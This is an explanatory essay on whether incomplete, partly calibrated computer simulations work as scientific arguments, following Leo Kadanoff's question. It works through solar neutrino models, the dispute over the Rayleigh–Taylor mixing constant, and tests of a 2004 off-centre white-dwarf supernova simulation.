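# Partly calibrated computer simulations as scientific arguments, compared with verbal reasoning

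## Kadanoff's question: can an incomplete simulation be an argument?

A computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, how a model of some system behaves, usually by solving equations approximately. Scientists depend on simulations most where they cannot experiment, as with exploding stars and the formation of galaxies. Many of the largest simulations in such fields are incomplete. They omit relevant physics that is unknown or too demanding for any computer, and their builders have tested only some of the rest against data. Researchers still publish and cite the results, and sometimes change their minds because of them. This raises the question of what kind of support such a result gives.

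The American physicist Leo Kadanoff raised this question in *Computational Scenarios*, published in *Physics Today* in November 2004. Kadanoff (2004) wrote that incomplete simulations represent "some sort of argument", and wondered whether they were "just a rhetorical device" or a real improvement on the older method of arguing in words, backed by order-of-magnitude estimates. An order-of-magnitude estimate is a short calculation, done by hand, that is meant to be right to within a factor of about ten. For example, a cook could estimate that a litre of cold water on a one-kilowatt ring needs about six minutes to boil.

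Kadanoff answered in a single paragraph. He argued that running a simulation tests a story in a way that words cannot, but that the program can also hide the story's weak points, which makes the computer a "useful but dangerous tool". He repeated the paragraph a decade later in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014), the written version of his 2011 London talk on receiving the Institute of Physics' Newton Medal. There he described the models he had in mind as "only partially calibrated" and as including only part of the physics.

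Kadanoff (1937–2015) was primarily a theorist. In the obituary *Leo Philip Kadanoff*, Brenner and Nagel (2016) trace his fame to his ideas about how matter behaves when it is about to change its character. He grouped a material into larger and larger blocks and worked out how the descriptions at different sizes relate. He also worked with simulations from his years at Brown University in the 1970s onward, and he taught at the University of Chicago from 1978.

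A Chicago centre's simulation of a supernova, an exploding star, that ignites away from its middle prompted Kadanoff's 2004 essay. The US Department of Energy funded the centre, and part of Kadanoff's own research, under a programme that tests the computing methods that the country's nuclear weapons laboratories rely on. He later called himself a minor member of the team behind the simulation. He therefore had an interest in judging it favourably, and he had also seen its weak points up close.

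### How a simulation is built

Kadanoff used to lecture on how water moves in a pan on a stove, and we can use the same example here. Water at the bottom warms, expands and becomes less dense than the water above it, so it rises and cooler water sinks.

Anyone who wants to simulate the pan starts from equations. They state that water neither appears nor vanishes, that forces change its motion as Newton's laws require, and that heat moves from hot places to cold ones. These equations hold at every point and every instant, and nobody can solve them exactly for churning water. So the modeller divides the pan into small cells, which together make up a grid, and the program stores one temperature, one pressure and one velocity for each cell. Time also advances in small steps. For heat spreading along a single row of cells, with the water at rest, the rule for one step is

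$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i + \frac{\kappa\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}\,\left(T_{i-1} - 2T_i + T_{i+1}\right)$$

where $T_i$ is the temperature of a cell, $T_{i-1}$ and $T_{i+1}$ are those of its neighbours, $\Delta x$ is the width of a cell, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $\kappa$ measures how fast heat spreads, about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ square metres per second in water. With cells a millimetre wide and steps of one second, the fraction comes to 0.14. A cell at 20 °C between neighbours at 24 °C and 20 °C then warms by 0.14 × 4, or roughly half a degree. The program does this sum for every cell and starts again for the next second.

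Even this tiny calculation can go wrong if the modeller chooses time steps longer than about 3.6 seconds. Small errors then grow from one step to the next until the temperatures swing wildly up and down. These swings come from the method of calculation, not from the equation or the water.

Resolution is how finely a simulation divides space and time, and increasing it takes much more computation. A square pan 20 centimetres across and 10 deep holds four million one-millimetre cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and requires at least twice as many time steps, so the work grows at least sixteenfold. Every modeller eventually runs out of computing power, and the simulation then leaves out swirls smaller than a cell. Those swirls still carry heat in the real pan, so the modeller adds a subgrid model, a simplified rule for processes too small for the grid. A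 common one treats the water as more viscous, and a better conductor of heat, than it really is, and the modeller decides how much more viscous.

The program also needs initial conditions, the state of the water at the start. If the simulated water begins perfectly still and is heated perfectly evenly, the equations allow the warm layer to stay under the cold one indefinitely. Real water always has some irregularity, so the modeller has to add some. The place and size of that irregularity affect where the first warm plume rises. Kadanoff pointed to the same difficulty in the supernova simulation, since nobody knew how likely a star was to ignite off centre.

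### Calibration, verification and validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain parameters until chosen outputs match observations. Someone simulating the pan could vary the strength of the subgrid rule until the simulated water boils after six minutes, as the real water does. The correct boiling time is then no evidence for the model, because the modeller adjusted the rule to produce it. Evidence has to come from a measurement not used in the calibration, such as the temperature halfway up the side. In a partly calibrated simulation, investigators have fixed or tested only some of the uncertain parts against data, and the others rest on judgement.

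Verification checks that the code solves its equations correctly. Programmers run it on a problem whose exact answer they know, or they make the grid finer and watch whether the result settles towards one value, which they call convergence. Validation checks that the equations and rules describe the real system well enough for the purpose, which requires measurements of that system, such as thermometer readings. Neither check replaces the other, because a program may solve the wrong equations correctly, or it may match the thermometer because two mistakes happen to cancel. Validation also depends on the purpose, since a simulation that gives a good boiling time may be useless for predicting where the plumes go.

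### Simulations that prove and simulations that explore

Kadanoff saw two ways for a simulation to be useful. The first is to prove something, in a much weaker sense than a mathematician's. He asked that the program model all the physical processes involved, and that its routines have held up through a long series of investigations open to general scientific criticism and to comparison with many kinds of observation. He thought only a few interesting calculations in physics met this standard.

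Kadanoff called the rest exploratory, meaning that they suggest how something might happen without establishing that it does. The components of an exploratory simulation represent the best available knowledge and need not be true. He thought such work was most effective when investigators simplified the situation to isolate what is essential in a new process, and he expected people to remember the result as a description in words and soon forget the numbers. His own work on heated fluids fits this. Before he had seen the flow in a colleague's laboratory, he drew a cartoon of it, with jets along the side walls, thin layers at the top and bottom, and mushroom-shaped plumes between them. By his account, the picture has held up, but the numerical predictions he made with it are out of date.

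Kadanoff put most of the field on the exploratory side: simulations of how moving fluids generate magnetic fields, most work on glass and on the fracture of solids, and most astrophysical calculations that involve turbulent mixing. He did not mean this as a criticism. Following the philosopher Robert Batterman, he argued that the most accurate models are not always the most worthwhile. He compared a good exploratory simulation to Watson and Crick's double helix, which was valuable at first for what it suggested about how biology might work. But he worried about the temptation to pass off one kind of result as the other. He complained that scientists write "supercomputer simulations show" when they mean that recent work has raised a possibility.

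### The Sun as a candidate for proof

Kadanoff suggested that calculations of how many neutrinos the Sun produces might be a case of proof. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that come from nuclear reactions in the Sun's core and pass through nearly everything. Their number is calculated with the standard solar model, which follows a star of the Sun's mass from its birth to the Sun's present age of about 4.57 billion years. The model gives the temperature and density at every depth and the flow of neutrinos. Even this model involves calibration. *Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy* (2026) treats the Sun's initial composition as a calibrated quantity. Modellers usually adjust it until the model star has the brightness and size of today's Sun.

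The astrophysicist John Bahcall worked on these predictions for forty years. In *Solar Models and Solar Neutrinos*, a 2003 talk, he recalled that he and his colleagues first calculated the neutrino flow in 1962 and 1963 for the chemist Ray Davis, who wanted to catch solar neutrinos in a detector filled with a chlorine compound. When Davis reported his first measurement in 1968, the prediction was about 2.5 times his upper limit. Bahcall did not then believe that anything fundamental was wrong. He had reason to be careful, because in the preceding six years the measured rate of one nuclear reaction had changed by a factor of 3.9 and the estimated ratio of heavy elements to hydrogen had fallen by a factor of 2.5.

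Sceptics could object, without using a computer, that the centre of the Sun might be slightly cooler than the modellers thought. Davis's detector mostly caught energetic neutrinos from the decay of boron-8, and their flow varies roughly as the 25th power of the central temperature. An overestimate of 1 per cent in the temperature therefore raises the predicted flow by about 28 per cent, and a centre less than 4 per cent cooler would remove the whole discrepancy of 1968. Many particle physicists were satisfied with this explanation. As late as 1990 two of them, Howard Georgi and Michael Luke, began a paper by remarking that the solar neutrino problem most likely had "nothing to do with particle physics".

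Sound settled the matter of the temperature. Waves travel through the Sun and make its surface rise and fall, and from their frequencies astronomers can work out the speed of sound at almost every depth. This speed depends on the temperature $T$ and on the average mass of the gas particles $\mu$. In symbols, with $c$ for the speed of sound,

$$c \propto \sqrt{T/\mu}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Because of the square root, a small percentage error in the temperature shows up at half its size in the speed of sound. A Sun 4 per cent cooler with the same composition would thus show a sound speed 2 per cent lower. In 1997 Bahcall, Pinsonneault and colleagues, in *Are Standard Solar Models Reliable?*, compared their models with new measurements and found typical differences below 0.2 per cent through almost the whole Sun, and 0.1 per cent for the best model. They had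 adjusted nothing to get this match. Another solar model, which one of the four authors, Jørgen Christensen-Dalsgaard, had published with colleagues and computed with an independent program, also agreed to better than 0.2 per cent. By contrast, a rival model with three free parameters, which its inventors had designed to shrink the neutrino discrepancy by mixing the Sun's core, missed the measured speeds by as much as 8 per cent. *Solar Neutrinos* put the agreement at more than forty times better than one would expect if a faulty solar model explained the missing neutrinos.

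The test had two gaps. The first was that errors in temperature and particle mass could cancel at every depth. Bahcall and colleagues admitted that they could not exclude this with mathematical rigour, and they appealed to Ockham's razor, the preference for the simpler explanation. The second gap concerned the reaction that makes boron-8. When they halved its rate in the model, the speed of sound changed by less than one part in ten thousand, although the flow of boron neutrinos falls in proportion to that rate. The sound waves had validated the temperature but did not test this rate, one of the numbers that mattered most, so the modellers depended on laboratory measurements for it.

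*Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation* (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2002) settled the question with measurements from a detector in a Canadian mine, a sphere of heavy water 12 metres across. Neutrinos come in three types, and the Sun makes only the electron type. One reaction in heavy water responds only to electron neutrinos, while another responds equally to all three types. The team measured 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million neutrinos in total. About two thirds of the Sun's boron neutrinos had therefore changed type on the way, which the accepted particle theory did not allow. The standard solar model had predicted a total of 5.05 million, with an uncertainty of around 20 per cent, and Bahcall himself called the close match accidental. Because the team compared two counts from the same tank, its finding that neutrinos change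 type did not depend on any solar model being right.

So the fault lay in particle physics, as Bahcall had been saying openly since the sound-wave comparison. There would have been no puzzle without the calculated figure, but more than three decades passed before most physicists accepted what followed from it. Bahcall attributed the delay partly to physicists' distrust of what anyone could learn about a place they could neither visit nor manipulate, though he was describing the doubts of people who disagreed with him. Still, the delay shows how much checking can go into the "long series of investigations" in Kadanoff's definition of proof.

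In the 2000s, more realistic modelling of the Sun's surface cut the estimated share of elements heavier than helium by 10 to 30 per cent, and standard models built with the lower figure no longer fit the sound-wave data. Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, doubt that the composition is the cause of the mismatch and report that the problem is not yet fully solved. *The Future of Solar modelling* (2025) lists groups that defend the higher figure and others that confirm the lower one.

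### Kadanoff's four claims

The solar calculations are trusted because of decades of outside checks. Few such checks are possible for an exploding star. Kadanoff made four claims about simulations of that sort, and each can be compared with the record.

1. A run checks whether a proposed story is consistent and complete. A writer can pass from "the bubble rises" to "the star explodes" without noticing that something is missing between them, whereas a program has to carry the story from start to finish. This is the internal check that Kadanoff found in simulations and could not find in words.

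2. Weak steps can hide in unexamined code. A large run involves far more arithmetic than anyone could read, and philosophers call this condition, in which no person can follow all the steps by which a result was computed, epistemic opacity.

3. Words may expose a weak argument better than computer output does. Anyone who hears that the centre of the Sun may be a little cooler can ask at once how much cooler, and what else would then change.

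4. Readers must rely on the integrity and care of the investigators. Outsiders rarely have the means to repeat a very large run, and the choices that shaped it may appear nowhere in the published paper.

Kadanoff hedged three of these claims: weaknesses "may" hide, words "may" do better, and computer arguments "often" force reliance on the people who made them. He did not hedge the claim in favour of simulation, which most needs a qualifier. He justified it by writing that a simulation must include "everything to make a star go boom", yet he also described these models as including only a portion of the physics. The two statements are compatible if "everything" means whatever the program needs to finish the run, including stand-ins for missing physics. But then a subgrid rule can hide a gap in the story as well as a vague phrase does, and a completed run shows only that the story is consistent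 given the stand-ins.

The 2014 text draws a harsher conclusion from the old paragraph. Kadanoff praised the well-controlled simulations of sharply defined systems that he and his students had run on smaller computers. He wrote that a simulation is meaningful when its makers can guarantee that it reflects what will happen in a specific situation, and that it has some value if it also answers a well-posed question. Otherwise it offers "nothing more than a scenario for some imagined event". He judged that very few of the largest and most expensive models answered well-posed questions, and that readers should be sceptical of the results of most of them. This is hard to reconcile with his 2004 essay, in which he thought that nothing was more valuable to science than a suggestion of how things might happen. He did not name the models he meant, though he had opened the London talk with a film of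 the exploding star that his own centre had computed.

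## Fluid mixing and the constant that simulations could not agree on

Kadanoff's doubts about simulated supernovae came partly from a simpler problem that researchers can study in a laboratory. In the supernova simulation, a bubble of hot, light material rises through the denser star around it. A light fluid rises in the same way whenever a heavier one lies above it, which physicists call the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. By 2004 the weapons programme that funded the Chicago centre had sponsored more than a dozen studies of it, by experiment, theory and computer. Kadanoff called their results "surprising and disturbing".

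### A law from units alone

If water lies on top of oil and the boundary between them is perfectly flat, nothing moves, because the pressure from below holds the water up evenly. But if the boundary has a ripple, the water sinks where the boundary dips and the oil rises where it bulges, so the ripple grows. Fingers of the heavy fluid, called spikes, drop into the light fluid, and bubbles of the light fluid rise between them. Their edges then curl up and break into turbulence, and a layer of mixed fluid spreads up and down from the old boundary. Acceleration has the same effect as gravity, so the instability also appears when an explosion drives light material against dense material.

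If viscosity and surface tension are too weak to matter, and the size of the original ripples has stopped mattering too, the depth $h$ of the mixing after a time $t$ can depend only on $t$, the acceleration of gravity $g$ and the two densities. Since $g$ is measured in metres per second squared, $gt^2$ is a length, and no other combination of these quantities gives one. The densities can enter only through their ratio, so $h$ must equal $gt^2$ times a number that depends on that ratio.

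The argument stops there. Goh, Brito Matehuala and Blanquart (2025), in *Self-similar scaling of variable-density Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence*, trace the usual form of that number to Youngs, who in 1984 assumed that the turbulent layer grows at a pace set by the early growth of a small ripple. This gives

$$h = \alpha A g t^2, \qquad A = \frac{\rho_2 - \rho_1}{\rho_2 + \rho_1}$$

where $\rho_2$ is the density of the heavy fluid and $\rho_1$ that of the light one. $A$, the Atwood number, measures the density contrast. It is 0 for equal densities and close to 1 when the heavy fluid is vastly denser. The remaining factor, $\alpha$, is a pure number that the argument leaves open.

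One can think of $\alpha$ as an efficiency. *Incompressible Rayleigh-Taylor Turbulence* (Boffetta and Mazzino, 2017) recounts a simple model from an unpublished note by Enrico Fermi and John von Neumann, in which a fraction $2\alpha$ of the gravitational energy released by the sinking fluid becomes motion of the plumes, and viscosity and diffusion use up the rest.

If a fluid is three times as dense as the one beneath it, $A$ is 0.5, and after one second $Agt^2$ is 4.9 metres. The mixing is then about 15 centimetres deep if $\alpha = 0.03$ and about 29 if $\alpha = 0.06$. Mixing to a depth of 30 centimetres takes 1.4 seconds in the first case and 1.0 in the second. In a burning star, the instability wrinkles the flame, which enlarges its surface and speeds up the burning. A factor of two in $\alpha$ could therefore change how much of the star burns before it flies apart.

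Theorists had some reason to expect a single value. A group at Stony Brook University argued that once the flow is well under way, $\alpha$ might be the same everywhere, though perhaps it depends on the density ratio.

### Simulations against an experiment

In 1998 Guy Dimonte, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, formed the Alpha Group, a consortium to find out whether the $t^2$ law holds and, if so, what $\alpha$ is. The Chicago centre took part with FLASH, the program it wrote for exploding stars. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* (Calder, Fryxell and colleagues, 2002) describes their tests of FLASH.

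They began with verification. When they sent a sound wave across the grid, for example, the error shrank about fourfold each time they halved the cell size, as it should for their method. For validation, they simulated a laser experiment in which a shock passes through layers of copper, plastic and foam. Copper spikes grew into the plastic, and their simulated lengths matched the measured 330 and 554 micrometres to within the experimental error of 25 micrometres. Part of this agreement came from calibration, because the team had chosen the numbers that describe how the three materials compress to roughly reproduce the observed shock speeds.

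The second validation test was the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. Dimonte and Marilyn Schneider had sealed two liquids in a plastic container and used an electric motor to accelerate it at about 68 times gravity. A sheet of laser light made a dye in one liquid glow, which showed how far the mixing had spread. With $A = 0.32$ they measured an $\alpha$ of 0.052 for the bubbles and 0.058 for the spikes. Calder and colleagues simulated a box 10 centimetres wide with $A = 0.5$ and a grid of 256 × 512 × 256 cells, and got 0.024 and 0.030. When they left out the first five seconds, the values fell to 0.021 and 0.026.

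Pictures of the simulated mixing layer closely resembled the photographs, but the simulated layer grew at about half the rate of the real one. The comparison was also loose, because the team had not matched the density contrast, acceleration or container shape, and nobody had measured the ripples in the experiment well.

Other groups had the same trouble. Kadanoff described a comparison in which about half a dozen groups ran simulations from the same agreed set of ripples. The experiment, the theory and one simulation gave an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.06, and the other simulations gave 0.03 or less. The matching simulation came from Glimm, Grove and colleagues (2001), in *A Critical Analysis of Rayleigh-Taylor Growth Rates*. Their program tracked the boundary between the fluids explicitly, whereas most codes let it smear across several cells. They attributed the low values elsewhere mainly to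 this smearing. But two of them, Glimm and Sharp, had also worked on the Stony Brook theory, so the theory and the matching simulation were not independent.

The consortium published its results in *A comparative study of the turbulent Rayleigh-Taylor instability* (2004), by Dimonte, Youngs and colleagues, several of them from the Chicago team. They ran several codes in three dimensions and started each with only short ripples, so that large bubbles could form only when small ones merged. After an initial period, the depth grew as $t^2$, and the bubbles had the same proportions as in experiments, about a third as wide as they were high. But $\alpha$ for the bubbles was 0.025 ± 0.003, compared with 0.057 ± 0.008 in experiments.

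The group attributed the low value to mixing on fine scales. A bubble that draws in heavy fluid becomes denser, so gravity drives it less strongly. This happened both in the codes that let the boundary between the fluids blur and in those that kept it sharp, which is evidence that blurring was not the whole explanation. The codes agreed with one another, but they shared a starting state that might have been wrong for the experiments.

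### Why a finer grid need not help

Calder and colleagues also checked whether their grid was the cause. They simulated a single ripple with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 cells per wavelength. On the coarse grids the two fluids blurred into each other, and a reasonable estimate of the growth rate required at least 25 cells per wavelength. Even then the result did not settle, and the finest grid did not produce the longest spike. The team attributed this to the increasing number of small swirls that appeared as the cells shrank.

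Kadanoff published a similar series of pictures from Calder, of a simulation that began with one symmetrical bump. On every grid but the finest, the left and right halves of the falling finger mirrored each other. On the finest grid the symmetry was lost, and Kadanoff wrote that the change had a substantial effect on the mixing. The starting state was symmetrical, so the asymmetry presumably grew from tiny arithmetic errors that coarser grids had damped out.

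The 25-cell rule also casts doubt on the team's run with many ripples, because the shortest ripples spanned only four cells each. Giving each of them 25 cells would have required a grid 1,600 cells across instead of 256, and roughly 1,500 times as much computation.

There is a mathematical reason for this behaviour. While a ripple is still small, it grows exponentially at the rate

$$\gamma = \sqrt{Agk}, \qquad k = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

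where $\lambda$ is its wavelength, so shorter ripples grow faster, without limit. Take $A = 0.5$ again. In a tenth of a second a ripple 10 centimetres long grows nearly sixfold. For one a millimetre long the formula gives a factor of about forty million, although the ripple would outgrow the formula long before that. However faint a disturbance is, a short enough wavelength will make it large in any given time.

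Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that can change drastically after an arbitrarily small change in the starting state. The Rayleigh–Taylor problem with a sharp boundary and neither viscosity nor surface tension is ill-posed in this last way. Real fluids avoid the difficulty, for example because surface tension stops all ripples below a certain wavelength from growing. For water above air, that wavelength is about 1.7 centimetres, which helps explain why water stays in a drinking straw when you close the top with a finger.

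A simulation without these effects still has a shortest wavelength, but the grid and the numerical blurring set it. Halving the cell size allows shorter ripples, which grow faster, so each refinement changes the problem being solved as well as the accuracy of the solution. Different methods may therefore approach different answers, and none is guaranteed to approach the behavior of the real fluids.

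The Chicago team left viscosity out because it hardly affects the large motions inside a star, and no computer could resolve the tiny scales on which it acts there. Calder and colleagues pointed out that including viscosity and surface tension would help them match a laboratory tank but would be of little use for a star.

Other groups include viscosity and diffusion and use grids fine enough to resolve them, which removes the runaway growth of short ripples. Their best-resolved runs still give an $\alpha$ of about 0.02 to 0.03. Ill-posedness can thus explain why the Chicago runs failed to converge, but it cannot be the main reason simulations give a lower $\alpha$ than experiments.

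### Why the experiments mixed faster

The leading explanation is that the experiments started with long ripples that the simulators had left out. When only short ripples are present, small bubbles have to merge into larger ones, which slows the growth. Long ripples that exist from the start grow on their own and soon dominate. They form easily in a tank, for example when someone pulls out the barrier between the fluids or the apparatus shakes. *Recent advances in the turbulent Rayleigh-Taylor instability* (2005) reports new simulations with varied starting ripples, and their results compared well with the experiments.

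If this is right, an experiment with only short ripples should give a low $\alpha$. Shimony, Huntington and colleagues tried this at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, and reported the results in *Determining the Self-Similar Stage of the Rayleigh-Taylor Instability* (2022). They machined short ripples into a plastic disc, pressed it against light foam and drove a blast wave through both. They found an $\alpha$ of 0.038 ± 0.008, between the values from the old experiments and the simulations, and concluded that the discrepancy was resolved.

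That was too strong, because the measurement was itself partly calibrated. The blast also stretched the target, which added nearly 30 per cent to the apparent width of the layer, and the team needed a model to subtract this. In the case that gave the main result, they set the model's initial ripple height to 3 to 4 micrometres to match the data, although they had aimed for about 1.

Thévenin, Gréa and colleagues (2024), in *The memory of Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence*, cite stronger support from another laboratory, where a well-controlled experiment agreed with the best simulations on an $\alpha$ of 0.02 to 0.03. Reported values overall range from 0.02 to 0.1. Their own study ran 467 simulations with different starting ripples, using about 30 million processor hours, to trace how the flow loses its dependence on its starting state. They conclude from earlier work that the flow seems to keep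 some trace of that state even in its final stage.

Some of the spread comes from how people measure $\alpha$. Many fit a curve to the depth of the layer and read off the coefficient of $t^2$. But the depth also contains terms left over from the start. By the formula that Boffetta and Mazzino give,

$$h = h_0 + 2\sqrt{\alpha A g h_0}\;t + \alpha A g t^2$$

where $h_0$ is the initial depth. Even when the layer has grown a hundredfold, dividing $h$ by $Agt^2$ overstates $\alpha$ by 23 per cent. A better method uses the speed at which the layer thickens. In *Direct Numerical Simulation of Rayleigh-Taylor Instability*, which describes a run on a grid of 3,072 cells in each direction, researchers concluded that fitting a curve to the layer's width cannot give $\alpha$ accurately at all.

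Two other explanations remain possible. One is that salt spreads through water about a thousand times more slowly than momentum does, but many simulations spread the two at the same rate, so the simulated fluids blend too easily. The other is the numerical blurring that Glimm's group blamed.

*Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading explanation with a neural network trained on many kinds of simulated flow, and then on a few simulations of this instability that started from short ripples. Given the opening frames of a further simulation, the network predicted an $\alpha$ near 0.02, matching the simulation. A second version, trained on two-dimensional slices of such simulations, was given the opening frames of real tank experiments. It predicted late growth with an $\alpha$ near 0.07,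 as in the laboratory, although it had not been trained on any experimental data.

This supports the view that the initial conditions make the difference, because the network had learned how the fluids move only from simulations with a low $\alpha$. The support is indirect, since the network does not solve the equations of motion. Ordinary simulations that start from the nominal conditions of an experiment come closer to the laboratory value but still do not match it exactly, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the origin of the gap as still debated.

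### The law and its constant

The argument from units correctly predicted $t^2$ growth, which both experiments and simulations show once the flow is well developed and has room to spread. It fails when its stated assumptions don't hold. Boffetta and Mazzino mention an experiment in a tall, narrow tank in which the layer grew more slowly than $t^2$. The argument had assumed that there was no second length, but the tank's width is one. The wavelength of long initial ripples is another.

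The factor $A$ is less well supported. Goh and colleagues simulated the late stage at many density contrasts and found that the conventional $\alpha$ of the whole layer rises with the contrast. The trend almost disappears if one replaces $A$ with half the natural logarithm of the density ratio, a form that two Soviet physicists, Belen'kii and Fradkin, derived in 1965. For fluids with a density ratio of ten to one, the logarithm gives a layer about 40 per cent deeper than the usual formula does with the same constant. *A theoretical one-dimensional model for variable-density Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2026) returns to the same derivation. The simulations in *Interfacial dynamics and energy cascade in immiscible Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2026) also gave a larger $\alpha$ for fluids with more surface tension, because it suppresses short ripples and leaves longer ones to dominate.

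An argument from units could not have supplied the constant, because it is a pure number. Simulations give a value, but only for the ripples their makers put in. Experimenters can try to measure or control those ripples in a tank, but nobody can do so inside a star. Kadanoff expected predictions of this instability to remain open to doubt however much effort went into simulating it.

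## The off-centre supernova of 2004 and its later tests

The Chicago simulation that prompted Kadanoff's essay begins with a white dwarf, the dense remnant left when a star like the Sun runs out of fuel. Many white dwarfs consist of carbon and oxygen. The heaviest have more mass than the Sun in a ball about 2,000 kilometres in radius, and a cubic centimetre of matter at their centre has a mass of more than 2,000 tonnes. In an ordinary star, gas expands when it heats up, and the expansion cools it, which keeps the nuclear burning steady. White-dwarf matter barely expands when heated, so any burning raises the temperature, which makes the burning faster.

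No white dwarf can have much more than 1.4 times the Sun's mass, a ceiling called the Chandrasekhar limit. A white dwarf that takes gas from a companion star may approach this limit. Carbon then begins to fuse in its core. The fusion simmers for about a century before accelerating out of control, and the star can then blow itself apart within a few seconds. Astronomers class the explosions of white dwarfs as Type Ia supernovae. Their light comes mostly from the decay of radioactive nickel, and their brightness is regular enough that astronomers can use them to measure distances. Astronomers discovered this way that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

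### Slow and fast burning

Nuclear burning can cross a star in two ways. In a deflagration, hot ash heats the fuel next to it until it ignites. The flame moves more slowly than sound, so the star has time to expand. In a detonation, a shock wave compresses the fuel until it ignites, and the energy released sustains the shock. The shock travels faster than sound, so the fuel ahead cannot move before the shock reaches it.

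The products depend on how dense the fuel is when the burning reaches it. Above about 100 tonnes per cubic centimetre, the fuel turns into iron, nickel and similar elements, and below about 30 tonnes it burns only as far as elements like silicon and calcium. The debris of real Type Ia supernovae contains both groups, with the lighter elements mostly on the outside. A white dwarf that detonated at once would produce far too much of the iron group. A deflagration alone burns too little of the star, so the explosion is too faint. Many modellers therefore began with a deflagration, let the star expand, and then let a detonation consume the rest. They did not know what sets off the detonation, so they usually started it by hand in their simulations.

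### From a bubble to a collision

Plewa, Calder and Lamb (2004), in *Type Ia Supernova Explosion*, proposed a trigger that would arise without such help. They simulated a white dwarf of 1.36 solar masses, made of equal parts carbon and oxygen, and lit it by replacing a ball of fuel 50 kilometres in radius with burnt material. The ball was centred 12.5 kilometres from the star's centre, so it covered the star's centre but extended further on one side.

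The ash was lighter than the fuel around it, so it rose as a bubble that kept burning at its edge, while the Rayleigh–Taylor instability wrinkled it. The bubble accelerated past the speed of sound and broke through the star's surface 0.9 seconds after ignition. By then the flame had burned only about 5 per cent of the star, too little to blow it apart.

The eruption pushed the outer layers of unburnt fuel sideways. Gravity kept them within about 1,000 kilometres of the surface as they flowed round the star, with the ash behind them. They passed the equator at 1.4 seconds and collided at about 1.8 seconds, at the point opposite the breakout. Because gravity holds the fuel in place while it collides, the team called the mechanism a gravitationally confined detonation.

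At 1.85 seconds the streams were arriving at 9,500 kilometres per second. The collision had compressed the fuel to 50 kilograms per cubic centimetre and heated it to 1.4 billion kelvins. Less than a tenth of a second later the density had passed 1.7 tonnes per cubic centimetre and the temperature was about 2.2 billion kelvins, which the team judged enough for a detonation. The detonation would start just above the surface and sweep through the star, which had expanded in the meantime. From the densities at that moment, the team estimated that it would make at most 0.71 solar masses of iron-group elements and at least 0.35 solar masses of lighter ones.

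The idea seems to have come from the computation. The team first looked for a detonation in the shock ahead of the rising bubble, and noticed what the surface layers did only after failing to get one. Kadanoff called the result "an attractive new mechanism", and it was exploratory by his own distinction.

### What the run contained

The program computed a flat half-slice of the star, and the team assumed that the star was symmetric around the axis through the bubble, so each cell represented a ring. The smallest cells were 8 kilometres wide. A carbon flame is between a thousandth of a millimetre and ten metres thick at the relevant densities, so no simulation of a whole star can resolve it. The program therefore used a subgrid model, which spreads the flame over several cells and moves it at a speed the modellers prescribe.

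Plewa and colleagues acknowledged that they had not backed all their predictions with simulations, and wrote that they had presented "a logical sequence of events". The published run stops as the detonation begins, so the star never explodes in it. This fits badly with Kadanoff's argument that a simulation must include everything that makes a star "go boom". They also warned that the ignition resembles laboratory attempts to confine fusion, which are "notoriously difficult and prone to instabilities", and asked for careful study of it. But they were confident in the basic components of the mechanism.

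Earlier models had usually ignited the star evenly around its centre, and the 2004 paper presented the mechanism as the result of dropping that symmetry. But its grid still imposed another symmetry, because every cell was a ring. The fuel therefore reached the far side from all directions at the same instant and met at a single point. In a real star, the streams might arrive unevenly or miss one another.

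### More grids and a third dimension

Röpke, Woosley and Hillebrandt (2007), in *Off-Center Ignition in Type Ia Supernova*, tested the mechanism with a different program. They first ran separate small simulations to find what conditions start a detonation. In these, they placed a ball of fuel, hottest at its centre, inside a larger, cooler region and observed whether a detonation spread.

| Fuel density (tonnes per cubic centimetre) | Radius of the hot ball | Lowest central temperature that worked |
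|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 km | 2.8 billion K |
| 10 | 8 km | 2.2 billion K |
| 10 | 30 km | 1.9 billion K |
| 3 | 120 km | 2.3 billion K |
| 1 | 900 km | none, up to 3.0 billion K |

The 2004 collision, at a little over 1.7 tonnes and about 2.2 billion kelvins, falls short of these conditions. A ball at 2.2 billion kelvins failed to detonate even at 3 tonnes, nearly twice the density. One of the two-dimensional runs by Röpke and colleagues reached 2.22 billion kelvins at 1.41 tonnes, close to the Chicago figures, and they counted it as a failure. However, the density in the Chicago collision was still rising, and Röpke and colleagues allowed that the 2004 result might be reasonable for its starting state and flame model.

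They then ignited simulated two-dimensional stars with a ball 200 kilometres off centre and repeated the calculation on five grids. The table shows the highest temperature in the colliding fuel and whether the fuel met the conditions for detonation.

| Cells in the grid | Ball of 50 km radius | Ball of 25 km radius |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 256 | 2.61 billion K, no | 2.40 billion K, no |
| 192 × 384 | 2.92 billion K, yes | 1.97 billion K, no |
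| 256 × 512 | 2.22 billion K, no | 2.60 billion K, yes |
| 384 × 768 | 2.53 billion K, no | 3.03 billion K, yes |
| 512 × 1,024 | 2.29 billion K, no | 3.83 billion K, yes |

Temperature alone does not decide the outcome, because in some runs the hottest gas was too thin to detonate. The scatter arises for the same reason that the fluid-mixing simulations failed to converge. The team started the flame as a smooth ball, so its ripples grew from grid errors. A finer grid makes smaller errors, so the flame wrinkles less and burns less fuel. But a real star has churned for a century before it ignites, and nobody expects its flame to start as a smooth ball.

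The results were scattered, but the collision was consistently hotter when the bubble burned less fuel on its way out. Burning makes the star expand, which spreads the collision over a larger volume of thinner material. Balls lit further from the centre reached the surface sooner, burned less and collided harder. In one series the peak temperature rose from 1.46 billion kelvins for ignition 50 kilometres off centre to 4.61 billion for 600 kilometres, which the team considered unrealistically far out.

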